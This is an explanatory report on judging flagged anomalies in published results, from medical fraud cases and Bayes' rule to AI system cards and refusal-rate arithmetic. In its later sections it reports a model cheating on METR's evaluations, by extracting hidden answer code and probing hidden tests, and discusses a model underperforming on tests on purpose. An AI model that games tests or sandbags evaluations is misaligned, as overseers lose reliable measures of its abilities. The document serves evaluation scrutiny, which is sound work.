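Statisticians argued over the case for years. In 2015, three commissioned by the university reported strong evidence of unreliable data in eight of Förster's papers. Critics objected to one of their measures because it could count against a researcher but never in the researcher's favour. Multiplying such a measure across many experiments will eventually make even honest data look damning. The original calculation does not have this flaw, but it gives only the probability of lines that straight if the data were genuine and met the test's assumptions. It does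 not give the probability that Förster was innocent, which depends on what else could have produced the lines. Later in 2015, he agreed to retract two more papers in a settlement with the German Psychological Society, without admitting misconduct.

*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a commentary on trials in spine research, argues that readers can find impossible or improbable data but only an investigation can determine the reason. By that standard, the statistics were strong enough to justify retracting Förster's paper but were much weaker evidence about who had altered the data, since either Förster or an assistant could have produced the straight line. LOWI could reasonably hold him responsible for a paper whose data he could not support, but it would have needed something like the earlier file versions in the Gino case to show that he had falsified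 the data himself.

### What happens when readers write to journals

Most flags never receive an investigation like Fujii's or Gino's. In the largest study described here, Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, the team wrote to journals about 891 papers that it considered potentially untrustworthy, and asked the editors to follow COPE's procedure. It sent the complaints between November 2017 and April 2024. By the end of that period, the editors had decided 263 cases:

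- 152 retractions;
- 75 expressions of concern;
- 6 corrections;
- 30 decisions to take no action.

The other 628 cases were still open. Allowing for these, the estimated median time to a decision was 38 months, and editors decided only 13% of cases within a year.

Shivantha and colleagues note that 86% of the decisions were retractions or expressions of concern, and take this as a sign that their methods for identifying problem papers are robust. But the decided cases may not be typical. The share of confirmed concerns would fall to 25% if every open case turned out to be harmless, and rise to 96% if every one turned out to be a problem. The team doubts that the decided cases were simply the worst, because some straightforward complaints have gone unanswered for a long time.

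The outcome also seems to depend on who handles the complaint. Wiley Blackwell's journals took no action in about 30% of the cases they completed, compared with about 1% at Taylor & Francis. Journals based in the Middle East had not decided any of their 46 cases. Some of this variation could reflect differences between the papers, but Shivantha and colleagues think authors are unlikely to send all their problematic work to the same journal.

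Not all the confirmed concerns amount to fabrication. Of the 227 retractions and expressions of concern, 134 (59%) were for false data and 43 were for plagiarism. A plagiarised paper may contain accurate numbers, and a journal can issue an expression of concern without proof of misconduct.

Raw data is more informative than summary tables, but it is not always available. *Experience With Communications to Medical Journals Requesting Investigation Into Published Articles*, an earlier report by an overlapping team (Mol, Thornton and Li), covers 18 data sets that authors had supplied and five editors shared with the team. The team found signs of possible fabrication in 14, mostly strings of numbers that repeated further down the file. The people who assessed the data had also made the complaints, so an independent check would be valuable. Another analyst can look for the same repeated strings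 in the raw data, but no summary table would reveal them.

A journal can also respond to concerns without addressing them. Bolland, Avenell and Grey describe one such case in *Responses to concerns raised about publications don't address the concerns raised* (2023). They had reported a group of trials on muscle and joint pain because the participants' starting characteristics did not fit the patterns that randomisation should produce, and many of the printed probability values differed from the ones they calculated. The journals addressed none of these concerns and planned no action on most of them. Readers of the trials would not know that anyone had objected. The lack of a correction therefore does not show that a flag was a false alarm.

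### Why there is no single rate

The proportion of flags that turn out to be fraud varies enormously with how people chose the studies to examine.

| Flagged work | Why people examined it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 trials in the New England Journal of Medicine | Carlisle screened all the trials he could find in the journal | No error in 5 (45%), mislabelled figures in 5 (45%), faulty randomisation in 1 (9%), no established fabrication |
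| 212 papers by Fujii | Colleagues had long suspected one author | Fabrication in 172 (81%), no conclusion on 37 (17%), no evidence of fabrication in 3 (1%) |
| 891 papers, mostly in women's health (Shivantha and colleagues) | The team used a checklist and followed up authors with known problems | Retraction or expression of concern for 227 (25%), correction for 6 (1%), no action on 30 (3%), no decision on 628 (70%) |

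Carlisle had no particular reason to distrust the New England Journal of Medicine's authors, so his flags there show what a broad search can find in one prestigious journal. Fujii's papers came from a single author whose work already looked false. An average of the 0% and the 81% would describe neither group. Shivantha and colleagues' papers don't provide a usable figure either, because they were chosen on suspicion and statistical anomalies were only one of the grounds for complaint.

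The investigations also differed in depth. In some cases the New England Journal of Medicine needed only to ask the authors about a label, and a week is too short to fully audit the patient records of ten trials. The committee in Japan looked for the records themselves. If the journal had examined its other ten trials as thoroughly as PREDIMED, it might have found more faults. The sample of 11 trials is also very small. If one in five such flags were due to fabrication, a sample of that size would still include no fabrications about 9% of the time.

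Flags on AI safety disclosures can come from routine screening or from checks prompted by an existing suspicion. Someone who checks every percentage in every system card for impossible values is screening much like Carlisle did, and should be prepared to find many wrong labels and undescribed test settings. Someone who examines one company's refusal rates after a former employee has alleged that managers removed failures has a much stronger reason for suspicion from the start. Both might find the same impossible 94.1%, and they could reasonably draw different conclusions about the company while asking it for the same records.

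## Working out how much a flag should change one's mind

Readers can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a flag should change their opinion of a developer. The rule combines the base rate of each explanation (how common it was before anyone found the anomaly) with the probability of finding such an anomaly if that explanation were true. A critic who flags a number often gives only a p-value, which is easy to misread.

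### Why a p-value is not the probability of innocence

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. If it is one in a million, many people will conclude that whoever produced the figures has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence.

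Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) explain the fallacy in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society on nurses and doctors suspected of murdering patients. They point out that the probability that a dog has four legs is not the probability that a four-legged animal is a dog. These cases resemble a flagged disclosure because nobody knows at the start whether there was any wrongdoing.

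*RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases* says that the group behind the report grew out of the Royal Statistical Society's concern about the trial of Sally Clark. Clark was accused of killing her two babies, and a medical witness testified that the probability of both dying naturally was 1 in 73 million. Critics have rejected that figure, but even a correct one would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. It is also very rare for a mother to murder two babies, so the court needed to compare how likely the two explanations were.

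The same comparison matters when many patients die under one nurse's care. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a particular health worker is a serial killer at about one in millions. Even if a cluster of deaths were a million times more probable under murder than under chance, chance might still be the more likely explanation. In 1988 an epidemiologist testified that there was about one chance in 100 trillion that so many cardiac arrests would happen by coincidence while the American nurse Jane Bolding was on duty. The judge acquitted her because the evidence showed she was present but did not connect her with a criminal act.

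Other evidence can greatly change the odds. Colleagues of the English doctor Harold Shipman noticed that an unusual number of his patients were dying, but the police did not at first find enough evidence to charge him. They later learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and that he had falsified medical records. Innocent doctors sometimes have a run of deaths, but almost never along with a set of altered wills. Innocence also becomes more likely if investigators look carefully for evidence that a guilty person would probably have left and find none.

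### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probabilities of two explanations:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

Green and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test detects 90% of the people who have it, and wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The prior odds are 999 to 1 against having the disease, so after a positive test they are 999/90, or about 11 to 1 against. In a million people, the test would give 900 true positives and 9,990 false ones. So a person who tests positive probably doesn't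 have the disease, even though the result is strong evidence for it.

A p-value is like the false positive rate of this test. It helps show how surprising the evidence would be if the innocent explanation were true, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the evidence would be under the alternative. The base rate has to come from somewhere else. A reader commenting on Brown (2017), *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, a blog post about Carlisle's screen, calculated that if 2% of studies were fraudulent, a result with a p-value of 1 in 10,000 would still have just under a 5% chance of being a false positive. That is 500 times the p-value, and the calculation doesn't allow for typos or badly run trials.

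### A worked example for an impossible percentage

An impossible percentage in a safety disclosure has at least four explanations, which a reader can weigh together using Bayes' rule. All the inputs in this example are invented.

Suppose that, before anyone checks a particular percentage, it has a 90% chance of being sound, a 7% chance of containing an honest error, a 2.5% chance of reflecting an undisclosed choice by the developer that favours itself, and a 0.5% chance of being deliberately misreported.

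A sound percentage can look impossible if the description of the test leaves something out. For example, a single run of 150 requests can't give a refusal rate of 94.1%, but an average over five such runs can. Suppose this happens to 1% of sound results. Honest errors produce impossible percentages more often, say 30% of the time, because a typo or a miscount can easily give a value that no whole number of refusals would produce. The chance is lower, say 20%, for undisclosed choices and deliberate misreporting, because someone who picks or alters results may still calculate the final percentage correctly.

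The table applies these inputs to 10,000 percentages.

| Explanation | Number of percentages | Chance of looking impossible | Number that look impossible | Probability after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound result | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 25% |
| Honest error | 700 | 30% | 210 | 58% |
| Undisclosed favourable choice | 250 | 20% | 50 | 14% |
| Deliberate misreporting | 50 | 20% | 10 | 2.8% |

The flag raises the chance that something is wrong with the number from 10% to 75%, which is a good reason to doubt it. It also raises the chance of deliberate misreporting more than fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.8%, but that is still too low to be a strong reason to accuse anyone.

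In this example, the flag is stronger evidence of honest error than of deliberate misreporting. Honest error was 14 times as probable as deliberate misreporting before the check, and the likelihood ratio of 1.5 (30% divided by 20%) makes it 21 times as probable. Both became more likely because the anomaly made a sound result less likely.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the inputs. Here is what happens if one assumption changes at a time:

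| Assumption | Sound | Honest error | Favourable choice | Deliberate misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 25% | 58% | 14% | 2.8% |
| 10% of sound results look impossible | 77% | 18% | 4% | 0.9% |
| Deliberate misreporting starts at 5%, and a sound result at 85.5% | 19% | 47% | 11% | 22% |
| Only 2% of deliberately misreported numbers look impossible | 26% | 60% | 14% | 0.3% |

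If developers often describe their tests incompletely, the flag loses most of its evidentiary weight, because sound results will be flagged too. A credible allegation from a former employee could justify a much higher starting probability of deliberate misreporting, and the probability after seeing the same anomaly would then be 22%.

Depending on how well people are assumed to cheat, a flag can even lower the probability of deliberate misreporting. A developer that runs a test several times and publishes the best run will report a possible percentage. If most deliberate misreporting is of this kind, an impossible percentage is more typical of carelessness, and finding one slightly lowers the probability of deliberate misreporting, from 0.5% to 0.3%. The flag raises that probability only if deliberate misreporting produces impossible percentages more often than the average for all published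 numbers, which is 3.6% with the original inputs.

The same reasoning applies to the content of an anomaly. *Fraud or typos?* (Lumley, 2017) discusses a trial that Carlisle's screen flagged because of one blood measurement. The difference between the groups was too large to be chance, but the measurement played no real part in the trial's conclusions, so a fraudster would have had little reason to invent it. Lumley thought it more likely that someone had typed 3.2 instead of 4.2. He also thought that confusing a standard deviation with a standard error was, if anything, evidence against fraud. A very small p-value can therefore rule out chance and still leave fraud less plausible than an honest mistake.

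### Several anomalies in the same direction

Suppose a critic finds five wrong numbers in a system card, all of which make the developer look better than the correct numbers would. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five would favour the developer is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If someone was slanting the results so that each error favoured the developer nine times in ten, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 19 in favour of slanting.

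That is substantial evidence. If honest error had been 21 times as probable as deliberate misreporting, the direction of the five errors would reduce that ratio to about 1.1 to 1. But the direction would not help to distinguish deliberate misreporting from undisclosed favourable choices, because both shift results in the developer's favour.

The calculation works only if the five errors are separate pieces of evidence. If they all came from one automatic grader that mistakes partial compliance for refusal, and so raises all five refusal rates, they count as one error. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, and honest error remains almost 12 times as probable as deliberate misreporting. If the errors are partly connected, the ratio will usually fall between 1.8 and 19. A critic who claims the full 19 needs some reason to think the errors arose separately, such as the use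 of different teams, graders and software.

Honest errors can also mostly favour the developer, without anyone trying to mislead, if testers recheck disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose that errors are initially as likely to make the model look good as bad, and that testers catch two-thirds of the unflattering errors but none of the flattering ones. Three flattering errors survive for every unflattering one, so 75% of the published errors favour the developer. The chance that five independent errors all favour the developer rises from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 4, and the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 2.5.

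Critics can create a similar imbalance. Green and colleagues describe how investigators who have settled on a theory tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and to notice and record such evidence more reliably. A critic who checks only the numbers that make a developer look good will mostly find errors in the developer's favor. To use the direction of errors as evidence, the critic should check all the numbers of a given type and decide beforehand whether the developer would prefer each one to be higher or lower, because it is easy to find a motive for an error after seeing it.

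An impossible percentage doesn't reveal the correct value, so a reader can't tell whether it is too high or too low until someone recounts the refusals. A reader who has five impossible percentages and no records therefore can't yet use the ratio of 19.

### Checking many numbers

System cards contain many figures, and software can check all of them. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about ten of 1,000 reported values even if all of them are sound. With the mixture of explanations in the worked example, a check of 1,000 percentages would produce about 36 flags, of which, on average, nine would be sound results, 21 honest errors, five favourable choices and one deliberate misreporting.

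A critic who publishes only the most striking flag can make it seem much more surprising than it is. Green and colleagues compare this with a lottery. A Californian couple once won two lotteries on the same day, which by one estimate had a probability of 1 in 26 trillion, but nobody seriously claimed that the lotteries were rigged. So many people play that we should expect some remarkable wins. Similarly, if 1,000 events happen at random over a year, the chance that eight or more fall on a particular day is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day has eight or more is over 93%.

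One remedy is a stricter threshold. Tausk (2022) notes in *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* that Carlisle implicitly suggests 1 in 10,000, unless several odd values turn up in studies by the same authors. At that threshold, a screen of 1,000 sound values would produce a false flag about one time in ten, but the stricter threshold would also miss more real problems.

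A stricter threshold doesn't reduce false alarms about impossible percentages, because a percentage is either possible for the stated number of questions or it isn't. These false alarms come from incomplete descriptions of the test, and finding out more about the test reduces them. Anyone who publishes a flag of either kind should also report how many values they checked and how many kinds of anomaly they looked for.

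The exception for repeated anomalies is reasonable, provided that they are independent. A screen of thousands of trials will produce some strange results by chance, but the same researcher is unlikely to turn up repeatedly by chance. Carlisle's approach has a better record when used this way. Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* describes how, in 2016, researchers used a variant of it to report problems in papers by the Japanese bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato. Their report eventually led to 27 retractions.

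### When the model of chance is wrong

To calculate a p-value, an analyst has to assume what the data would look like if nothing were wrong. This assumption is the null model. If it doesn't describe how people actually produced the data, the p-value can be extremely small even when everyone behaved properly.

In 2003 a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders. A criminologist had testified that the probability of so many deaths occurring by chance while she was on duty was 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital where she worked. This is a mistake, because the product of several p-values can be small even if each is unremarkable. For example, the product of ten p-values of 0.5 is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians also criticised how investigators had collected the data and said the model was too simple. According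 to Green and colleagues, the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

The judges at her original trial had asked her to explain the deaths, and she couldn't. Independent experts later found many possible causes she hadn't known about. For example, the hospital had started moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive to medium care at about the time deaths on her ward increased. A court that considers only murder and coincidence will treat evidence against coincidence as evidence of murder, and so convict people when the deaths had other causes that nobody has thought of.

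Green and colleagues also use an invented example to show how much a small mistake can matter. A nurse works mainly in the mornings, when more patients die. A test that ignores the time of day gives a p-value of 0.017, which looks suspicious, but a test that allows for it gives 0.378. Then they suppose that the investigators are slightly biased and count two more deaths as suspicious on the nurse's shifts and two fewer on other shifts. Even the test that allows for the time of day now gives 0.031, and the one that ignores it gives 0.0007.

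Statisticians found similar weaknesses in Carlisle's screen of 5,087 trials, which combined the differences between groups at the start of each trial into one probability. Stephen Senn's *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* identifies three, each of which has a counterpart in AI safety disclosures.

Carlisle combined measurements as if they were independent. He converted each measurement's p-value into a z-score (the number of standard deviations from what chance would typically produce), added the scores and divided by the square root of their number. If *k* scores have a correlation of *r* with one another, the result is too large by a factor of √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For ten measurements with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 1.9, so a combined score that should be 2 comes out as about 3.85. Chance would produce a score above 2 about one time in 44, but a score above 3.85 only about one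 time in 17,000. Safety scores are likely to be correlated too, since one model produces all of them and the same grader often marks them.

Nick Brown, who helped to devise the GRIM test, reworked three of the flagged trials. In a trial of a hepatitis drug, one of the three measurements was the sum of the other two. Leaving out this total changed the p-value from 0.00002 to 0.001. In another trial, someone had probably mistyped an average IQ. In the third, the authors had apparently labelled standard deviations as standard errors, which implied that patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 80 years. When Brown corrected the labels for the ages, the p-value went from 0.006 to 0.79.

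Senn's second criticism is that Carlisle assumed simple randomisation, like tossing a coin for each patient. Many trials deliberately balance the groups, for instance within each hospital, which makes them more alike than coin tosses would. Carlisle's method can wrongly flag the resulting data as too good to be true. An AI developer does something similar when it gives two models the same 150 requests. Related models tend to fail on the same requests, so their refusal rates may be much closer than on two separate random samples.

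The third is that journals prefer positive results. A chance imbalance at the start of a trial can affect its outcome, and therefore how likely it is to be published, so published trials are not a random sample of all trials. AI developers also select what they release. If a developer keeps training a model until it passes a refusal test, the published scores will cluster above the pass mark even if nobody alters a number.

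In *Issues in the statistical detection of data fabrication and data errors* (2017), Piraino tested Carlisle's method using simulations and its results for real trials. The simulations showed that the method depended on assumptions that genuine trials could easily violate. Using retraction as a stand-in for fraud or serious error, he found serious problems with the method's precision (how many flagged trials are bad) and sensitivity (how many bad trials it flags). He concluded that Carlisle's results should not be taken as a sign of widespread fraud or error.

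Carlisle largely agreed. In a reply to Senn, he wrote that when chance seems a poor explanation, the correct default is to assume that the model is wrong. He thought that wrong assumptions probably explained most of the mismatch in his data, honest error a small amount, and fabrication possibly a tiny part. He added that retracted trials had fitted his model worse than the others, so the method was detecting something.

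Yes-or-no results, which are common in AI safety tests, create a further problem. Carlisle used his method only for measurements such as age and weight, but others have applied it to yes-or-no data. Tausk gives the example of two groups of 100 patients, where each patient has a 5% chance of a "yes". A standard test gives a p-value of exactly 1 whenever the two counts are equal or differ by one, which happens in about 38% of honest comparisons. An analyst who treats p-values close to 1 as suspiciously good will wrongly flag all of these, however strict the threshold. An analyst would make the same mistake by comparing two models that each comply with about five harmful requests in 100 and treating nearly equal counts as suspicious.

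### Inputs that nobody has measured for AI disclosures

The worked example had to use invented inputs because there is no public measurement of the real ones for AI safety disclosures. The missing figures are:

- how often published safety results are wrong because of honest error, an undisclosed favourable choice or deliberate misreporting;
- how often a sound result looks impossible or inconsistent because the description is incomplete;
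- how often each type of misreporting leaves an anomaly that outsiders can see;
- what share of honest errors favour the developer;
- how often several errors in one disclosure have the same cause.

The medical investigations cannot fill these gaps, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of each explanation before a flag, and the investigations show what people found after one.

The invented figure of 1% for sound results that look impossible may be too low, given how often Reuel and colleagues found basic settings missing from benchmark results. A missing setting doesn't always make a percentage look impossible, but failing to report the number of runs or excluded items easily can.

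This false-alarm rate would also be the easiest input to measure. Someone with access to a developer's item-level records could recalculate every percentage in a system card and count how many correct ones fail a check based only on the published description, without having to judge anyone's motives. The base rate of deliberate misreporting is much harder to estimate, because proven cases exclude developers that misreport skilfully enough to avoid being caught.

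## Telling mistakes, elicitation choices and deliberate bias apart

An analyst can rule out explanations for a flagged number one at a time, even though nobody has measured how often developers misreport. The best order is to check for ordinary mistakes first, then odd behaviour by the tested model, then elicitation choices, and finally the developer's motives. The early checks take little effort, since many need only the published document and some arithmetic. An analyst who begins with motives will usually find one, because developers have an interest in almost every number they publish.

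### Ordinary mistakes

The denominator is the best thing to check first, because dropped items or repeated runs can explain a percentage that looks impossible, as in the hypothetical example of a 94.1% refusal rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 55.78% on 322 questions about virology experiments. Each answer is either right or wrong, but 55.78% of 322 is 179.6, which is not a whole number. Five runs of the full set would explain the score, with 898 correct answers out of 1,610. Five is the smallest number of complete runs that fits, and it also fits the adjusted score of 63.11% on the same test. On two other biology tests in the card, the smallest numbers that fit are three and seven. OpenAI may have varied the number of runs, lost a few responses, or given partial credit on those two tests, which have written answers.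 These explanations are all innocent, and OpenAI could say in one sentence what happened.

Error bars cause similar confusion. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) includes an example from Ted Sanders of OpenAI. If a test has 150 questions and the model answers each one ten times, the sample size could be 150 or 1,500. For a score of 80%, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points with a sample size of 150 and 1.0 with 1,500. Using 1,500 is right only if ten answers to one question are as informative as answers to ten different questions, and they rarely are. Two honest teams could therefore publish very different error bars for the same data. Readers also need to know whether the bars show one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide on each side.

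Two documents may also give different scores for the same model because they report tests of different versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. It also merges two categories of harmful content, "hate" and "harassment", that used to have separate scores. Someone who compared the cards without reading these notes could mistake the differences for contradictions.

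Graders and test questions can be faulty too. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, that one of its models did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, so a model could lose many points through no fault of its own. The Astra card describes errors in the other direction. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. (It succeeded against the public version after another 12 hours.)

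An analyst can test a suspected mistake by checking what else it would have changed. A faulty grader should have affected every model it marked, including competitors' models and older ones, while a typing error should affect one cell in a table and leave the underlying log correct. If a proposed fault explains only one embarrassing number, the analyst should ask for records that show it.

Corrections to system cards are fairly common. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview after one day, removing a quotation that came from a different model and updating an outside reviewer's findings to match the latest version of the reviewer's report. Even prominent cards therefore contain honest mistakes, though corrections cover only the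 mistakes that somebody noticed.

### The tested model's behaviour

If the arithmetic and the grader seem sound, the next possibility is that the model earned its score in a way the testers did not intend. The clearest example comes from METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, shortly before its release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated during the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests.

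The estimate depends enormously on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

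Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure, which is the standard rule, seems fair because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But the rule underestimates the model if it could have done the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so this rule is less neutral than it sounds. Dropping 14 awkward requests can distort a refusal rate in much the same way. Counting the attempts as successes has some justification, because finding a hidden answer takes some skill, even if it is not the skill the test was meant to measure.

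If OpenAI had published only the first number, 11.3 hours, a critic who saw the logs could have accused it of hiding a much more capable model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and below Claude Mythos. If OpenAI had published only the third number, it would have seemed to be boasting. METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

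METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. It also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers who made different choices could therefore honestly report different cheating rates for the same model.

A model can also do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when researchers told it to. That doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it means a low score on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't always prove low ability. One possible sign of deliberate underperformance is a score worse than guessing. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It scored 0.0%, as did a version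 trained not to refuse, although picking one candidate at random would be right about a fifth of the time. Deliberate underperformance would explain this, but so might the fact that nobody had told the model that only one candidate was correct. It may have named several each time, or none, which someone reading the transcripts could check within minutes.

Remembering training data can inflate a model's score, as cheating can. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that this score is too high, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that to get in. OpenAI also built a version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, which better measures the model's ability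 to exploit new flaws.

### Elicitation choices

The remaining innocent explanations concern how hard the testers tried. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own standard, which is that testers should approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, using powerful settings, versions that rarely refuse for safety reasons, and the best available tools. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better method. An analyst can compare each test with this standard and note where the test falls short.

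The Astra card gives some idea of how much these choices can change a danger score. All the figures below come from the card, including those from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | Choice | Score one way | Score the other way | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge, 60 questions | Refusals as failures or as successes | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Refusals as failures or as successes | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
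| Errors in published lab protocols | Refusals as failures or as successes | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Refusals as failures or as successes | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Predicting how coronaviruses enter cells | Standard model or version trained not to refuse | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting the effects of protein changes | Standard model or version trained not to refuse | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
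| Long hacking tasks (Irregular) | Average success rate or share solved at least once | 59% | 90% | None given |

The scoring of refusals changed the conclusion on one of the four tests. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly (63.3%), and counting its 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct raised the total to 54. Excluding those 16 questions would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. A reader who saw only the raw score would conclude that Astra knew less than experts do, although it lost most of its points by refusing or evading questions.

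OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to, and someone might get it to do so. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes this as a choice between the risk of overstating a model's ability and the risk of missing it. She considers the choice defensible and partly disclosed, but objects that the card doesn't identify it as a value judgement rather than a technical step. It also has the drawback of making a more cautious model look more dangerous. OpenAI attributes the big jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to extra refusals.

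This choice works against the developer's interest in a low danger score, so it is poor evidence of bias. It is not very strong evidence of good faith either, because the adjustment probably had little consequence for OpenAI. Astra's raw scores on two of the other tests were already above their thresholds, and OpenAI was already treating the model as high-risk in biology.

The number of attempts affected results on the hacking tasks more than most of the other choices affected results on their own tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the ten tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 27%. "Solves 60% of long hacking tasks" and "succeeds 27% of the time" would both be accurate, the first for an attacker who can keep trying and the second for someone with only one attempt.

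Using a version of the model trained not to refuse made little difference on the two prediction tests, and that version did worse on one of them. Training a model not to refuse can slightly change its abilities, so the two versions may differ in more than how often they refuse. OpenAI says it reported the higher of the two results for the protein test, which is the cautious choice.

Tools and reasoning effort may matter more, although the clearest examples come from tests of general ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize, which runs puzzle games for AI models, as saying that Astra scored 63% with one set of connecting software and 99% with another. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5's score on a difficult coding test rose from about 11.5% to 30.9% as Anthropic raised the model's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting. If a danger test is equally sensitive,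 a developer could move a model across a threshold by changing these settings, without altering any results. The GPT-5.6 card addresses this by plotting scores at different levels of effort.

Safeguards are another common source of apparent contradictions, because scores with and without filters measure different things and can both be correct. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public product, so the results should look worse than what users experience. Outside testers may also have the filters removed to see what the model knows, as in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

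A single discrepancy can reflect several of these choices. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra, and OpenAI reports that the model scored 57.8% on what appears to be the same virology test. That differs from both of OpenAI's own figures, 55.78% and 63.11%, mostly because the three scores follow different scoring rules. SecureBio left refusals out of the count, and doing the same with OpenAI's figures gives about 60.2%. SecureBio also tested an earlier version of the model, and either that or ordinary variation between runs could easily account for the remaining 2.4 points.

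### Signs that separate a defensible choice from a biased one

Once the analyst knows which choice produced a number, they still need to work out why the developer made it. Six signs help, but each can mislead.

| Sign | Honest error | Aggressive elicitation choice | Deliberate bias | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The card describes what the testers thought they had done | The setting is in the card, perhaps in fine print, but other results are missing | The card hides or misdescribes the setting | Honest developers leave out many settings, and a disclosed choice can still be slanted |
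| A plan fixed beforehand | The plan is sound and someone carried it out wrongly | There is no plan, or it is loose enough to allow several settings | Someone broke the plan and concealed it, or wrote it afterwards | A plan can be slanted from the start, and good testers abandon a plan when a test breaks |
| The same rule for everyone | The fault affects all results that went through the same process | The developer tunes the test for its own model only | Only unwelcome results disappear | A uniform rule can still favour one model, and testers can't always run a rival's model in the same way |
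| Closeness to a threshold | The error is as likely far from a threshold as near it | The settings change when a score comes close | An altered score falls just on the convenient side | Some honest scores will fall near a threshold by chance |
| Unreported alternative runs | Testers discarded runs for faults they recorded at the time | The card contains the most convenient of several valid runs | The developer knew that a missing run was the right one to report | All testing involves trial runs, so their existence proves nothing |
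| The reply when asked | A specific explanation and a correction, even an embarrassing one | A defence of the setting, without the other results | Explanations that change or that nobody can check | Lawyers make honest companies slow and vague, and a careful liar can be specific |

The most informative signs are usually unreported runs and unequal rules, because they show how the developer treated results it did not like. Closeness to a threshold is the weakest sign, because an honest developer can be expected to get scores just above or just below one now and then. Samadi discusses a 2024 case in which OpenAI had fixed its persuasion thresholds in advance, GPT-4o's written arguments then "marginally" crossed from low risk to medium, and OpenAI reported the crossing.

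When a score falls just below a threshold, the date the threshold was set matters more than the size of the gap. Astra scored 0.528 on a test of predicting how well virus shells assemble, against a threshold of 0.600 that OpenAI calls preliminary. The gap is meaningful evidence if OpenAI chose 0.600 before it saw the result. If it chose the number afterwards, even with expert advice and the best intentions, a sceptic could say that it set the threshold to suit the score.

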